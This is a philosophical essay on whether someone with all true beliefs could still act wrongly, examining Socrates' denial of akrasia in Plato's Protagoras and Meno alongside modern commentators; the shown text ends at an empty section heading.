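# Can a person with all true beliefs still act wrongly? Truth, virtue and the Socratic denial of akrasia

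## What the question asks

Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about why people act wrongly. Socrates traced all wrongdoing to ignorance. On his view, called Socratic intellectualism, anyone who knows what is best will do it. Aristotle objected that this conflicts with what everyone observes, because people seem to know what they should do and then do something else. *Teaching Socrates, Aristotle, and Augustine on Akrasia* (2015), an article for college teachers, presents the choice as between a failure of intellect and a failure of feeling or will, and adds that moral education and punishment should depend on the answer. One way to test the Socratic view is to imagine a person whose beliefs are all true and ask whether that person could still act wrongly.

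Take an ordinary case. Ana owes a friend money. She knows the friend needs it tonight, she believes she ought to repay it, and she spends it on a trip. At least five things could explain what she did:

- A factual error. She thinks the friend's brother will cover the rent if she doesn't.
- A moral error. She accepts in a general way that debtors should pay, but thinks a friend's claim gives way to a chance that won't come again.
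- A lapse. She had the right belief, and by the time she booked the trip she had lost it or it had gone out of her mind.
- Outweighing. She believes as she pays for the trip that she ought to be repaying her friend, and she wants the trip more.
- Indifference. She believes she ought to repay, and the belief doesn't move her at all.

Real acts often mix these five, and other writers classify wrongdoing differently. Milo (1984), in *Immorality*, argued for at least six types of immoral behaviour, where Aristotle had suggested two, wickedness and moral weakness. Gimbel and Stern (2025), in *Moral Mistakes, Lapses in Judgment, and Fuck-ups*, want a full taxonomy, with families and species of error. The five are enough for a question about belief, since they differ in what Ana believes at the moment she pays.

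### What true belief rules out

If Ana believes every truth and nothing false, she can't be making a factual error, or a moral one, provided there are moral truths to get right. She could still have a lapse, but only if she keeps the belief that she ought to repay, because without it she would no longer believe every truth. She can keep that belief without thinking about it, as a sleeper still believes that Paris is in France. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omniscience* calls knowledge occurrent when the knower has the proposition in mind and dispositional when she doesn't. Ana could hold every true belief dispositionally and book the trip without once thinking of the debt. To rule this out, she would have to attend to all her beliefs at once, which no human does.

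Most of the trouble comes from outweighing, which philosophers call akrasia (from a Greek word for lack of mastery): acting freely and intentionally against one's own judgement of what is best. That judgement is called the agent's "better judgement", meaning a judgement about which option is better overall, whether or not the judgement itself is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) gives the example of a diner who picks chocolate mousse over dry cereal although he judges the cereal healthier. His choice isn't puzzling, because health is only one consideration and he still thinks the mousse is the better dessert. It would be puzzling if he thought the cereal was better all things considered and freely chose the mousse.

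Donald Davidson, whose 1970 essay shaped the modern debate, gave three conditions for such an act. The agent does it intentionally, believes that an alternative is open to her, and judges that the alternative would be better, all things considered. Tappolet's *Weakness of Will* adds that the agent must hold this contrary judgement while she acts, since otherwise she may have changed her mind. If she also has the judgement in mind at the time, the akrasia is clear-eyed. Ana's akrasia is clear-eyed if she presses "pay" while thinking that the money should be going to her friend. If some compulsion left her unable to do otherwise, her act isn't akratic.

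Akrasia and wrongdoing can each occur without the other. Holton (2009), in *Akrasia*, separates what a person judges morally best from what she judges best in other ways, and points to Davidson's toothbrush example. A man in bed decides that, everything considered, he would do better to stay there, but he gets up to brush his teeth anyway. He is akratic, though nothing moral is at stake. Ana might think that morality requires her to repay, but that the trip is worth doing wrong. She would then do wrong while following her better judgement. Whether someone with only true beliefs could be in that position depends on whether a wrong act can ever be best overall, which is a separate dispute. To avoid that dispute, we can suppose that repaying is best overall as well as morally required, and that Ana thinks so.

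The better judgement can also be false. Suppose Ana had convinced herself that debts to friends don't count, and then repaid the money out of pity, against her better judgement. Tappolet, following Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, calls this "inverse" akrasia, in which the agent does right by failing to do what she thinks best. A person with all true beliefs can't do right in that way, because her better judgement is always correct. If she acts against it in a case like Ana's, she acts wrongly.

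That leaves indifference. Whether someone with all true beliefs could be indifferent to acting rightly depends on what moral judgement is. Motivational internalism is the view that sincerely judging an act right necessarily brings some motivation to do it. Externalists deny this, and think the link between judgement and motivation, however reliable, depends on a desire the person might lack. The test case is the amoralist, someone who makes sincere moral judgements but is not moved by them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) explains, internalists usually reply that such a person doesn't understand moral terms or doesn't mean what he says, like an unrepentant criminal who, hoping for a shorter sentence, tells the judge he knows he did "wrong". Externalists think there are real amoralists and, as Bromwich (2013) notes, appeal to everyday examples, with candidates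 including psychopaths and people with depression.

So an internalist will say that an indifferent Ana never believed she ought to repay. But most internalists today claim only that moral judgement brings *some* motivation, which a stronger desire can defeat and depression can remove. To reach Socrates' conclusion, an internalist would have to make the much stronger claim that this motivation always outweighs competing desires.

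### What "all true beliefs" includes

If "all true beliefs" means only that none of a person's beliefs are false, the question is easy, because she might have few beliefs. If Ana had never wondered how her friend was managing, everything she believed could be true and she could still do wrong through ignorance. On the interesting reading, she believes every truth and nothing false. Philosophers who define omniscience as knowing every truth can usually leave out the second condition, on the grounds that nobody can know something and also believe its denial. The condition is needed here because it is less clear that merely believing something rules out believing its denial. People do seem to hold inconsistent beliefs when they don't consider them together.

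Patrick Grim raised a technical worry about completeness in 1988, when he argued that there is no set of all truths. If there were such a set, we could choose any truth in it, and for each subset there would be a separate truth about whether the chosen truth belongs to that subset. There would then be at least as many truths as subsets. But Georg Cantor proved that a set always has more subsets than members, so the supposed set would leave out some truths. Alvin Plantinga replied that one can talk intelligibly about every truth without gathering them into a set. Ana's case doesn't depend on who is right, because she needs only the truths that bear on what to do with the money tonight.

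Truths about her own choice cause more difficulty. If Ana already believes, truly, that she will spend the money, it is hard to see what she has left to decide, and akrasia on Davidson's definition requires her to think that she could still repay it. Philosophers of religion face a similar problem in the apparent conflict between God's foreknowledge and free action. Several, including Richard Swinburne, respond that an omniscient being need not know future free actions. The same restriction seems sensible for Ana, so that she believes all the truths that could inform her decision, but not the truth about what she will decide.

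The person's true beliefs must also include some that are easy to overlook, such as beliefs about which person they are and what time it is now. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), Perry describes following a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was the shopper. He had believed all along, correctly, that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he changed his behaviour only when he came to believe that *he* was making one. Perry also describes a professor who wants to be on time for a meeting and knows that it begins at noon, but who sits still at noon until he comes to believe that it begins *now*.

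Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, took the point to its limit. He imagined two gods who know exactly which possible world they inhabit, and who therefore know every true proposition, if a proposition is just a set of possible worlds. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna. The other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. If the thunderbolts were killing people, a well-meaning god could know every true proposition and still not know that he was the one who had to stop. Ana could likewise believe that a certain Ana owes a debt due on a certain evening and do nothing about it, if she had forgotten her name or lost track of the date. This is a familiar kind of ignorance, and using it to refute Socrates would be too easy. "All true beliefs" should therefore include beliefs about what is true from where the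 believer stands, such as "I owe this" and "it is due tonight".

It is less clear whether we should assume that a person with all true beliefs also knows what someone else's suffering is like. Ana can truly believe that her friend will spend the night frightened and have little idea what the fright is like. Linda Zagzebski holds that an omniscient God must also have what she calls omnisubjectivity, a perfect grasp of every conscious being's first-person perspective. Lovering likewise uses a notion of omniscience that covers experience as well as propositions. Much everyday unkindness looks like a failure to imagine what it does to people, so a person with all true beliefs could more easily act wrongly without such knowledge. But including it is also a problem, because a grasp of someone's fear seems to be more than a belief. And if nobody could fully grasp the friend's fear without being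 distressed by it, then assuming that Ana grasps it already gives her a motive, and any good behaviour that followed would be due partly to feeling.

True belief is also different from knowledge. On a standard account, knowledge is justified true belief that meets a further condition excluding lucky successes. If Ana believes she ought to repay because she read it in her horoscope, her belief is true but isn't knowledge. In Plato's text, Socrates denies that anyone acts against what he "either knows or believes" to be better, yet the power he praises elsewhere in the dialogue is that of knowledge. Knowledge might lead Ana to keep her word when a lucky true belief would not.

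### If there are no moral truths

So far "I ought to repay" has counted as a truth. Moral realists think it can be one, because they believe there are moral truths that people discover. Two rival views deny this, and each changes the question in a different way.

According to the error theory, which J. L. Mackie defended in 1977, moral claims try to state facts, but they are all false because the facts they require don't exist. If Ana had no false beliefs, she would lose her belief that she ought to repay, which was the only one that counted against the trip. The literal answer to the question would then be that she can't act wrongly, but only because nobody can. Mackie's reason for denying moral truths bears directly on Socrates's denial of akrasia. He thought that an objective good would have to move anyone acquainted with it to pursue it, whatever else they wanted, and he found nothing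 in the world like that. Most realists answer that moral truths need no such power, so a person might grasp one and be too weak-willed to act on it.

Non-cognitivists hold that moral judgements express desires or other attitudes rather than beliefs. McNaughton (1988), in *Moral Vision*, describes the picture behind this view, in which creatures with certain feelings and needs react well to some actions and badly to others, and those reactions are the source of value. On this view, Ana could have every true belief, including what her friend needs and what will happen if the money doesn't arrive, and still not mind.

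Hume gave an early and vivid version of that thought in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*. When Oedipus killed Laius, he didn't know that Laius was his father, and knowing it would have changed what he took himself to be doing. Nero knew that Agrippina was his mother, and knew every other circumstance of the act, when he had her killed. Hume concluded that people detest Nero because they feel something he had hardened himself against, not because they see a relation he overlooked. A realist can accept the story and say that Nero either missed the truth that the killing was wrong or saw it and didn't care. Hume thought there was no further fact to miss, so the remaining question is whether full information would change a person's feelings. He evidently thought it would not for someone like Nero.

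### Three answers

Suppose, then, that there are moral truths and Ana believes them all. On the Socratic view, which Plato's *Protagoras* defends with an argument about measuring pleasures and pains, she would repay the money. If she takes the trip instead, she must have been ignorant of what was best, at least at that moment. On the virtue view, which descends from Aristotle, she could believe everything correctly and still take the trip, because right action also requires a settled excellence of character that includes well-ordered desires and feelings. A third view holds that being moral consists in having desires that fit how things really are. Ana's desire for the trip could then be a kind of mistake even if all her beliefs were true, although on the usual account only beliefs are supposed to match the world.

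## Socrates' argument that knowledge is never overcome by pleasure

In Plato's *Protagoras* (W. R. M. Lamb's 1924 translation), Socrates tries to persuade Protagoras, a famous sophist who charges for lessons in how to live, that nobody can be both very brave and very ignorant. In doing so, he asks what Protagoras thinks of knowledge. Most people, Socrates says, treat it as a slave that passion, pleasure, pain, love or fear can drag about. He thinks that it rules, so that once someone has learned what is good and bad, nothing will sway him to act against that knowledge. Protagoras agrees and adds that it would be disgraceful for him, of all people, to deny it.

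In *Where Socratic Akrasia Meets the Platonic Good*, Pasnau (2021) treats this short exchange as an argument in its own right. Its premise is that "knowledge" names an ideal that includes acting on what one knows. He finds the same idea in the Confucian philosopher Wang Yangming, who held that people who "know" but don't act do not yet know. No example could refute this claim, because anyone who acts badly turns out not to have had knowledge in the ideal sense. For the same reason, we can't use the argument to predict what Ana will do. If she takes the trip, it follows that she lacked knowledge, but her beliefs may all have been true. Socrates admits that most people won't accept his view of knowledge, and he goes on to argue with them on their own terms.

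### The argument in steps

His opponents are "the many", ordinary people whose answers he supplies himself. They think that people often know what is best, and could do it, but do something else because pleasure overcomes them. Socrates takes his cases from food, drink and sex. Consider a man who has had enough to drink and is about to order another bottle. Say that the bottle will bring him a pleasure of 3 tonight and a pain of 8 tomorrow, and that going home will bring neither. Plato gives no numbers, but he does treat pleasures and pains as amounts that a person can weigh. The argument then goes like this:

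1. The man knows that ordering the bottle is bad, and he could go home, but he orders it because pleasure overcomes him. This is the popular account, which Socrates wants to show is ridiculous.
2. The bottle is bad only because of what follows from it. The many have no complaint against the 3 in itself. They object to the 8, just as they call surgery good, in spite of the pain, because of the health it brings.
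3. The many can't name any good or evil that doesn't come down to pleasure or pain. So the good is pleasure and the bad is pain.
4. "The good" can therefore replace "pleasure" in the popular account. The man does what he knows to be bad because the good overcomes him.
5. The good that overcame him was not worthy to win, or he would have made no mistake. A good can be unworthy in this way only by being smaller or fewer, as 3 is smaller than 8.
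6. So "being overcome" means taking 8 units of bad to get 3 units of good. Socrates then puts "painful" for "bad": the man takes 8 units of pain, knowing it to be painful, to get 3 units of pleasure.
7. It makes no difference that the pleasure comes tonight and the pain tomorrow. Near and distant pleasures differ only in amount, and a practised weigher who puts everything on the scale will find a loss of 5.
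8. People who choose wrongly between pleasures and pains have measured them wrongly. What the many call being overcome by pleasure is therefore ignorance.
9. If the pleasant is the good, nobody who knows or believes that he could be doing something better will go on doing something worse.

### From pleasure to any single value

Step 3 is a form of hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only good. Protagoras resists it at first and says it is safer to hold that some pleasant things aren't good. Socrates twice invites the many to name some other good, and tells them they can still take back what they have said. Plato is hostile to hedonism elsewhere. Pasnau notes that in the *Republic*, Socrates answers the suggestion that pleasure might be the good with "Hush!" Shaw (2015) reads the hedonism of the *Protagoras* as central to a group of popular mistakes, including the belief that wisdom is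 weak. Wolfsdorf (2006), in *The Ridiculousness of Being Overcome by Pleasure*, also denies that Plato endorsed hedonism, and finds comedy in how readily the sophists do. The sophists stand to gain from the argument, because if bad choices come from ignorance, people have a reason to pay for lessons.

If these scholars are right, Socrates has refuted the many by using a premise he thinks false. That would be fair in a debate, but the argument would not apply to Ana, who believes only truths, unless some true view of value could replace hedonism and still support the conclusion.

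Pasnau imagines a blood donor whose nurse offers her two needles that work equally well, one she will hardly feel and one that is rather painful. The donor would wonder whether she had misunderstood the question. He thinks that without some bizarre background story, nobody could make sense of her choosing the painful needle, because the needles differ in only one respect that matters to her. The same would hold for any single value, not just pleasure, provided that it was homogeneous, meaning the same in kind wherever it occurs.

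Socrates' argument requires more than that values be commensurable (measurable in a common unit). Pasnau points out that everything he bought last year has a price in the same currency, and that he might still find shoes irresistible while knowing they were worth less than other things he could buy. Something about shoes in particular draws him, whereas if shoes and groceries mattered to him only as sources of the same thing, he could be drawn only by how much of it they provided.

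Homogeneity matters because a person can be keener on one kind of value than another. Suppose an option's pull on someone equals the amount of value she sees in it multiplied by her keenness on that kind of value. If there is only one kind of value and she is equally keen on all of it, the option in which she sees more value always has the stronger pull. With two kinds, the option she judges worse can have the stronger pull. Say Ana sees 5 units of value in keeping faith with her friend and 3 in seeing the sea, and her keenness is 1 for the first kind of value and 2 for the second. The pulls are then 5 and 6, so she takes the trip while judging it worse.

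Pasnau admits that Plato never states the requirement of homogeneity. *Measurement, Pleasure, and Practical Science in Plato's Protagoras* (Richardson 1990) questions the usual assumption that the dialogue's hedonism supplies a single uniform measure. But step 5 is hard to defend without something like homogeneity. Socrates claims there that the good can be unworthy of the bad only by being smaller or fewer. If goods differed in kind, one could also be unworthy by being the wrong kind, as when someone breaks a promise for the sake of a joke.

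### Swapping words inside a belief

Even if two terms name the same thing, replacing one with the other can make a true report of someone's beliefs false. "Oedipus thought he was killing a stranger" is true, but it becomes false if "his father" replaces "a stranger". Socrates makes this kind of replacement in step 6, where "knowing it to be bad" becomes "knowing it to be painful". A drinker who had never thought about hedonism might know that the bottle was bad because his doctor had told him so, without having any idea that its badness consisted in pain. The replacement in step 4 doesn't change the report of what the man knows, but it has a similar weakness. "Pleasure overcame him" describes what attracted him, and he may have wanted the bottle as something pleasant without ever thinking of it as good.

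Socrates protects his argument by getting the many to agree that the good is pleasure before he substitutes one word for the other. Pasnau takes everything that follows to depend on that agreement, so the argument applies only to people who see their own choices this way. Ana, who has all true beliefs, is then the best possible case for Socrates. If all goods consisted in a single thing, she would believe that they did, including the good of the trip and of the repayment. She could be an exception only if she failed to bring these beliefs together when choosing, which would be a lapse.

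### What is ridiculous about the popular account

Socrates calls it ridiculous to say that a man does what he knows to be bad because the good overcomes him, but he doesn't make clear why it is ridiculous. Scholars have disagreed about the reason since the 1960s.

Wolfsdorf finds a contradiction. If good things overcame the man, he argues, the action must contain more good than bad. But the action was a mistake, so it must contain more bad than good. With the drinker's numbers, 3 would have to be both smaller and larger than 8. The many probably don't have to accept the first claim, that the action must contain more good than bad. They think the smaller good had the greater force, and when the questioner asks whether it was worthy to win, they answer that it wasn't. This isn't contradictory, because a good can win without deserving to, as a candidate can in an election.

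In a 1966 article, Gerasimos Santas located the absurdity in human psychology. On his reading, as Wolfsdorf reports it, Socrates relies on psychological hedonism, the thesis that people always try to get as much pleasure as they can. If this is true, nobody who expected to lose 5 by ordering the bottle and nothing by going home could order the bottle. The popular account conflicts with this thesis, but the many have no reason to accept the thesis, because they believe that people do give in to pleasure against their own judgement. Clark, in *The Strength of Knowledge in Plato's Protagoras*, objects that on this reading Socrates would be begging the question.

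The thesis also appears too late in the text to serve as a premise. In the passage about weighing, Plato's Greek could mean either that people *must* take the larger pleasure or that they *should*. Wolfsdorf shows that Plato uses the construction in both senses elsewhere, but reads it here as "should", because nothing Socrates has said by then would lead the many to hear it as a psychological law. Socrates does say near the end that it is not in human nature to pursue what one thinks bad in preference to the good, but by then, as Clark points out, he has finished with the many and is talking to the sophists.

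Clark proposes a weaker premise, that nobody knowingly ruins their own life. He builds on Socrates' repeated use of the word "salvation". The art of measuring pleasures and pains is supposed to save our lives, and it does so only if we act on its results. Someone who supposedly has the art might work out that the bottle is a bad choice and order it anyway. Clark argues that if her life depends on choosing correctly, she can't have understood what was at stake, so she didn't have the art.

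This premise is much easier to believe than psychological hedonism, but it covers fewer cases, because a loss of 5 on one evening does not ruin a life. Clark concedes, following C. C. W. Taylor, that Socrates ignores the difference between being right regularly and being right every time. Someone with all true beliefs would know exactly how little harm one bottle does over a lifetime, so Clark's premise doesn't explain why she would refuse it.

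Pasnau reports that Agnes Callard, writing in 2014, doubted that anyone could extract an outright contradiction from the passage. According to *Ignorance in Plato's Protagoras* (Liu 2022), Callard is one of a few scholars who take the ignorance Socrates has in mind to be a failure of self-knowledge, in which people are wholly or partly ignorant of their own ignorance. A drinker who says "I know this will cost me 8" would then be wrong about himself, because he doesn't know it. Ana could not make that mistake, since it involves a false belief about what she knows. This reading still needs a reason to think that every such drinker is mistaken about himself. The fact that he goes on to drink can't be the only evidence, or Socrates would again be assuming his conclusion.

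Pasnau also thinks the absurdity is psychological, but he doesn't appeal to a general law about what people pursue. Everyone agrees that akrasia is irrational, and people often act irrationally, so Socrates must show that the drinker's state of mind would be unintelligible. Homogeneity is supposed to make it unintelligible by leaving nothing in the lesser option that could attract him.

This seems to me the best reading, because it explains why Socrates spends so long on hedonism before he substitutes one word for another. It still relies on an assumption about motivation, though a weaker one than Santas's. The donor's choice is obvious only if she minds pain. If a deep depression had left her indifferent to it, she might see which needle hurt more and still take either. The example shows that someone who cares about only one value in a choice won't knowingly choose less of it, but not that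 believing something is valuable makes a person care about it.

### The art of measurement

Socrates still has to give the many another explanation of why the drinker drinks, and he bases it on a comparison with eyesight. Things of the same size look larger when they are near, and equal sounds seem louder. He suggests that pleasures and pains also seem greater when they are near. Suppose that tonight's pleasure of 3 looks like 6, and tomorrow's pain of 8 looks like 4. The man sees a gain of 2 and orders the bottle. By morning the pleasure is far off and looks like 1, while the pain is present and feels like the full 8, so he regrets what he did. The art of measurement would correct for distance, as a ruler does for the eye, and give the same loss of 5 whenever he used it. Socrates postpones the question of what exactly this art is.

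On this account the man isn't akratic. When he orders the bottle, he thinks it is the better choice because he has made a factual error about the size of the pleasures and pains involved, though he may have judged them correctly earlier in the evening. Someone with all true beliefs couldn't make that error. If every apparent case of akrasia were like his, Socrates would have shown that complete true belief rules out akrasia, at least where pleasure is the temptation.

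Some cases don't seem to fit Socrates' account. Obdrzalek (2023), in *Evaluative Illusion in Plato's Protagoras*, cites the Stanford marshmallow experiments, in which a scientist offered children aged three to five one marshmallow at once, or two if they waited fifteen minutes. Only about a third waited. As Obdrzalek says, it seems extraordinary to suppose that the others judged one marshmallow now to offer more pleasure than two later. The case is also awkward for an argument from homogeneity, because marshmallows are about as uniform as goods can be. If the children judged correctly, a difference in time was enough to make them take less of the same thing.

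This difficulty is hard to see in the example of the two needles because both would hurt now. If the nurse offered the mild needle today or the painful one next month, plenty of people would choose to wait, and we would understand them, even if they admitted that they were being silly. Socrates may be right in step 7 that the date of a pleasure has no bearing on its value, but the date could still affect how strongly the pleasure moves someone. To reach his conclusion, he must also claim that dates influence people only by distorting their beliefs about the amount of pleasure or pain.

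Scholars disagree about why near pleasures seem larger. Devereux, Brickhouse and Smith, and Singpurwalla have each proposed that a non-rational desire for what is close at hand inflates its apparent value. That would explain the illusion, but it raises a problem for Socrates. If such a desire can make a person misjudge a pleasure, it might also make her pursue it even when she has judged it correctly. Obdrzalek therefore defends the older reading, on which the error is purely one of judgement. She speculates that we picture imminent pleasures more vividly, that the picture is itself pleasant, and that this leads us to overestimate the pleasures themselves.

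Storey instead thinks that people err because they fail to see that health and wealth are valuable for the pleasure they bring, and so can't compare them with food and drink. Obdrzalek replies that Socrates calls the remedy a study of excess and deficiency, which suggests that the mistake is about size. She adds that the many have already agreed that pleasure and pain are the only good and evil, so the error Socrates still has to explain can't be a failure to see this.

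An illusion can also persist after it has been corrected. Pasnau mentions the Müller-Lyer lines, which are equal in length but look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. He says it is hard to see how someone who has measured them could still believe they were unequal. But they still look unequal. Liu likewise separates how things appear from what a person believes: a plate of pastries can appear particularly good to someone who remembers the health risks and leaves it alone. With the lines, the persisting appearance does no harm, because the only aim is to judge their lengths correctly. At the bar, the bottle may still look like a 6 to a man who believes it is a 3, and that appearance may tempt him. Socrates says that measurement would take away the power of such appearances, but he argues only that it would reveal the truth.

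Sermamoglou-Soulmaidi (2025), in *The Power of Knowledge in Plato's Protagoras (352a8-358e6)*, offers the most recent defence of this step. Critics call Socrates' view wildly counterintuitive because people also act on non-rational desires. She replies that they have overlooked the special sort of knowledge he means. An agent with the art of measurement knows what is good regardless of how near or far off it is, and she argues that it is "at least plausible" to expect the agent to act on that knowledge, even against a strong contrary desire. This is a good case for thinking that such knowledge would help greatly, since many bad choices do seem to depend on the nearness of the reward. But Socrates said that nothing would *ever* overcome knowledge. If the contrary desire can still be strong, he needs to explain why the agent never acts on it.

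Anger is harder to fit into the account than pleasure. Socrates began with a list of rivals to knowledge that included passion, love and fear. Wolfsdorf thinks the argument extends easily to them, and his explanation of fear is plausible, since a frightened person may overestimate a future pain. But a man who smashes a plate in a rage, knowing he will have to sweep it up, doesn't seem to have overestimated anything. Socrates would have to identify some satisfaction that the man expected from smashing the plate and valued too highly.

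### From knowledge to belief

Pasnau distinguishes two kinds of akrasia that Socrates might be denying. *Knowledge akrasia* is doing something one knows to be bad while knowing that one could do something better. *Belief akrasia* is defined the same way, with belief in place of knowledge. Socrates first denies knowledge akrasia, then in step 9 extends the denial to anyone who has "knowledge or thought" of a better course.

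Clark thinks Socrates isn't entitled to add belief to his claim about knowledge. Socrates introduces belief only after he has finished refuting the many, and Clark concludes that the refutation defends the strength of knowledge but doesn't address the modern notion of akrasia. If so, the argument doesn't cover a person whose beliefs are true but fall short of knowledge.

Wolfsdorf has a simple explanation of why Socrates brings in belief. Socrates has just described ignorance as having false beliefs about important matters, so he now has to cover both people who pursue what really is best and people who pursue what they wrongly think is best. He holds that both follow their beliefs. On this reading, knowledge never has to overcome pleasure to guide what a person does. Its advantage is that it is true, and a true belief would guide the person equally well for as long as they kept it.

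The logic of the argument favours extending it to belief as well as knowledge. As Pasnau observes, steps 4 to 6 work the same way whether the drinker knows that he will suffer 8 units of pain or merely believes it. If it is absurd to accept what one believes to be 8 units of pain for 3 of pleasure, the absurdity can't depend on how well justified those numbers are.

But Pasnau denies that Socrates has ruled out belief akrasia for everybody. Socrates ends by saying that yielding to oneself is nothing but ignorance, and that self-control is wisdom. Scholars usually take this to mean that yielding to oneself, in the ordinary sense, never happens. Pasnau replies that elsewhere in Plato the phrase "nothing but" always explains a thing rather than denying that it exists. He adds that if akrasia never happened, every fool would have self-control, and it would be odd to call self-control wisdom.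 He concludes that ordinary people do act against their better judgement because they have not grasped that all value is at bottom the same, and that only someone who has grasped this is immune to akrasia.

Socrates seems to make a stronger claim than this reading allows, since he says that *no one* willingly goes after what he thinks bad. To narrow the claim, Pasnau has to supply a condition from much earlier in the discussion, where Socrates asked the many whether a pleasant life was enough for them. But the earlier steps don't adequately support a universal denial of akrasia, so Socrates' argument better supports Pasnau's narrower conclusion. Liu's reading also leaves room for people between the wise and the ignorant. She thinks that someone who lacks knowledge can avoid ignorance by staying alert to how appearances deceive, as Socrates himself does.

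### Whose pleasures go on the scale

Drinking the bottle hurts only the drinker, but Ana's trip hurts her friend. When Socrates explains why the many call some pleasures bad, he mentions disease and poverty, which fall on the person who had the pleasure. So even a perfect measurer, weighing only her own pleasures and pains, might find that taking the trip was the better choice. She would then act wrongly without being akratic or misjudging the amounts of pleasure and pain.

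Socrates gets the sophists to agree that actions aimed at a pleasant and painless life are honourable, and that honourable work is good and useful. He then argues that going to war is honourable, therefore good and therefore pleasant, so a coward who refuses to go must be ignorant of what he is refusing. Protagoras assents with growing reluctance and finally stops answering. His reluctance is understandable, since a soldier who expects to die in agony could reasonably doubt that going to war is pleasant. In the *Gorgias* and the *Meno*, Plato has Socrates argue separately that nobody wants what is bad for them.

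Even if Ana puts everyone's pleasures and pains on one scale and judges that she ought to repay her friend, Socrates' argument doesn't yet show that she will. Say that the trip gives her a pleasure of 3 and causes her friend a pain of 8. The two amounts are the same in kind but belong to different people, and most people feel their own pleasures more keenly than other people's pains. To extend the example of the needles to Ana, Socrates would have to show that whose pleasure or pain it is, like whether it comes tonight or tomorrow, can't move someone who has seen that it doesn't affect the value.

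### If there is more than one kind of value

Many philosophers think Socrates goes wrong by assuming a single kind of value. Wiggins (1980), in *Weakness of Will, Commensurability, and the Objects of Deliberation and Desire*, argues that Aristotle never supposed there was a common measure for the noble, the useful and the pleasant. Aristotle calls the idea of universal commensurability absurd, and denies that even knowledge and money have a common measure. On Wiggins's view, the lack of a common measure makes akrasia intelligible. If Ana repays the money, she does the better thing, but she misses the sea and sunshine, and the satisfaction of keeping faith doesn't replace them. The donor who picks the milder needle gives up nothing. So Ana's choice of the trip makes a kind of sense that the donor's choice of the painful needle wouldn't.

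The trip and the repayment may still be comparable even if this objection is right. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) explains, values are incommensurable in one sense if they can't be reduced to a common measure, whereas two options are incomparable if neither is at least as good as the other. If Ana's options were incomparable, she would have no better judgement to act against. But people often rank things that they can't measure in the same unit. Someone can be sure that a close friendship matters more than a good meal without knowing how many meals it is worth.

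In *Plato on Commensurability and Desire* (1984, with Rosalind Hursthouse), Martha Nussbaum argued that believing in a common measure would change people's feelings as well as their decisions. Love, fear and grief would take on "an altogether different character". Grief would change because, if a friend mattered only as a source of 40 units of value, a new friend worth 40 would replace the old one without loss. Nussbaum warned that people who lived by this belief might bring about "the end of human life as we currently know it".

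This partly supports Socrates, because it explains how a belief about value could remove akrasia by removing the separate attachments that tempt people. But if values really are plural, a person with all true beliefs will believe that they are. She will see that the trip offers something the repayment doesn't, so akrasia will still be possible for her. The argument from homogeneity applies to her only if value is in fact homogeneous, and it is hard to find anything, even pleasure, for which that is plausible. The pleasures of wine and conversation, for example, seem to differ in more than amount.

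Michael Stocker, whose *Plural and Conflicting Values* Pasnau cites, thought that akrasia would be possible even if there were only one value, because a person's feelings can diverge from her judgements. A convinced hedonist might agree that tomorrow's concert would give her more pleasure than tonight's wine, and still want the wine more. The strength of her desire would vary from one pleasure to another, even though pleasure was all she desired, so she would not always have the stronger desire for the option with more value.

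Pasnau gives the best Socratic reply, which is that grasping that value is homogeneous takes more than agreeing with a theory. People can accept hedonism after a long argument and be seduced again by particular pleasures the same evening. Someone who has really grasped that value is homogeneous responds, in every choice, only to how much of the one value is at stake. Stocker's hedonist doesn't yet respond this way, so on this view she is not a counterexample. She is still ignorant, even though she would assent to every true sentence about the wine and the concert.

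But whether a person responds to amounts of pleasure in every choice depends on what moves her as well as on what she believes. Two people could agree about every amount, while only one of them is moved in proportion. If a Socratic says that the other doesn't truly grasp the amounts, he is defining grasping them to include the desires that true beliefs were supposed to produce. It then follows trivially that anyone who grasps what is best will want it most.

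## Whether anyone can want what is bad

In two other dialogues Socrates argues from what people want, without talking about measuring pleasures. Everybody wants good things, he says, so people who go after bad ones must have mistaken them for good. If he is right, a person with all true beliefs could never want anything bad, and it would be hard to see what could lead her to do wrong.

### Nobody wants to be miserable

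In Plato's *Meno*, in *Plato in Twelve Volumes, Vol. 2* (1924), a visitor named Meno defines virtue as desiring honourable things and being able to get them. Socrates puts "good" for "honourable" and asks whether anyone desires anything else. Meno thinks that some people desire bad things, and that some of them know the things are bad. Socrates answers him like this:

1. To desire a thing is to want to have it.
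2. Some of these people think the bad thing will benefit them. They don't know that it is bad, because anyone who thinks a thing beneficial thinks it good.
3. People who mistake a bad thing for a good one are really desiring the good.
4. The rest know that the thing will harm them. They must also know that harm makes people miserable, and that miserable people are "ill-starred".
5. Nobody wants to be miserable and ill-starred.
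6. So nobody desires bad things.

Meno gives in. Socrates concludes that wanting good things can't be part of what makes someone virtuous, since everybody does it.

Step 6 doesn't follow as easily as Meno thinks. A smoker may dread lung disease, know that smoking causes it, and still want a cigarette with her coffee. She wants the cause of the disease without wanting the disease. Barney, in *Plato on the Desire for the Good*, notes that Socrates seems to assume that nobody can want a cause without wanting its effect. This assumption is doubtful as a description of people, though it may be good advice.

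The argument would work if people wanted everything purely as a means to happiness. A smoker would then stop wanting a cigarette once she saw that it would make her less happy. Barney doubts that Plato thought of desire like this, because the goods Meno lists, such as gold and high office, attract people directly, without any thought of long-term welfare. She reads Socrates as making the more modest claim that people can want a thing only if they first see it as valuable in some way, for example as pleasant, honourable or liberating. The smoker meets that condition, and so does Ana, who thinks her trip will be fun.

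Haslanger's handout for philosophy students, *Socrates on Weakness of Will*, gives Socrates the stronger premise that people desire what they judge to be best *overall*. If people also do what they desire whenever they can, akrasia is impossible. But nothing in the *Meno* supports the word "overall". The smoker judges that smoking is bad for her overall, and Socrates gives no reason to think she must therefore stop wanting to smoke. He establishes at most the modest claim, which is compatible with akrasia.

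### The poisoned quiche and the tyrant

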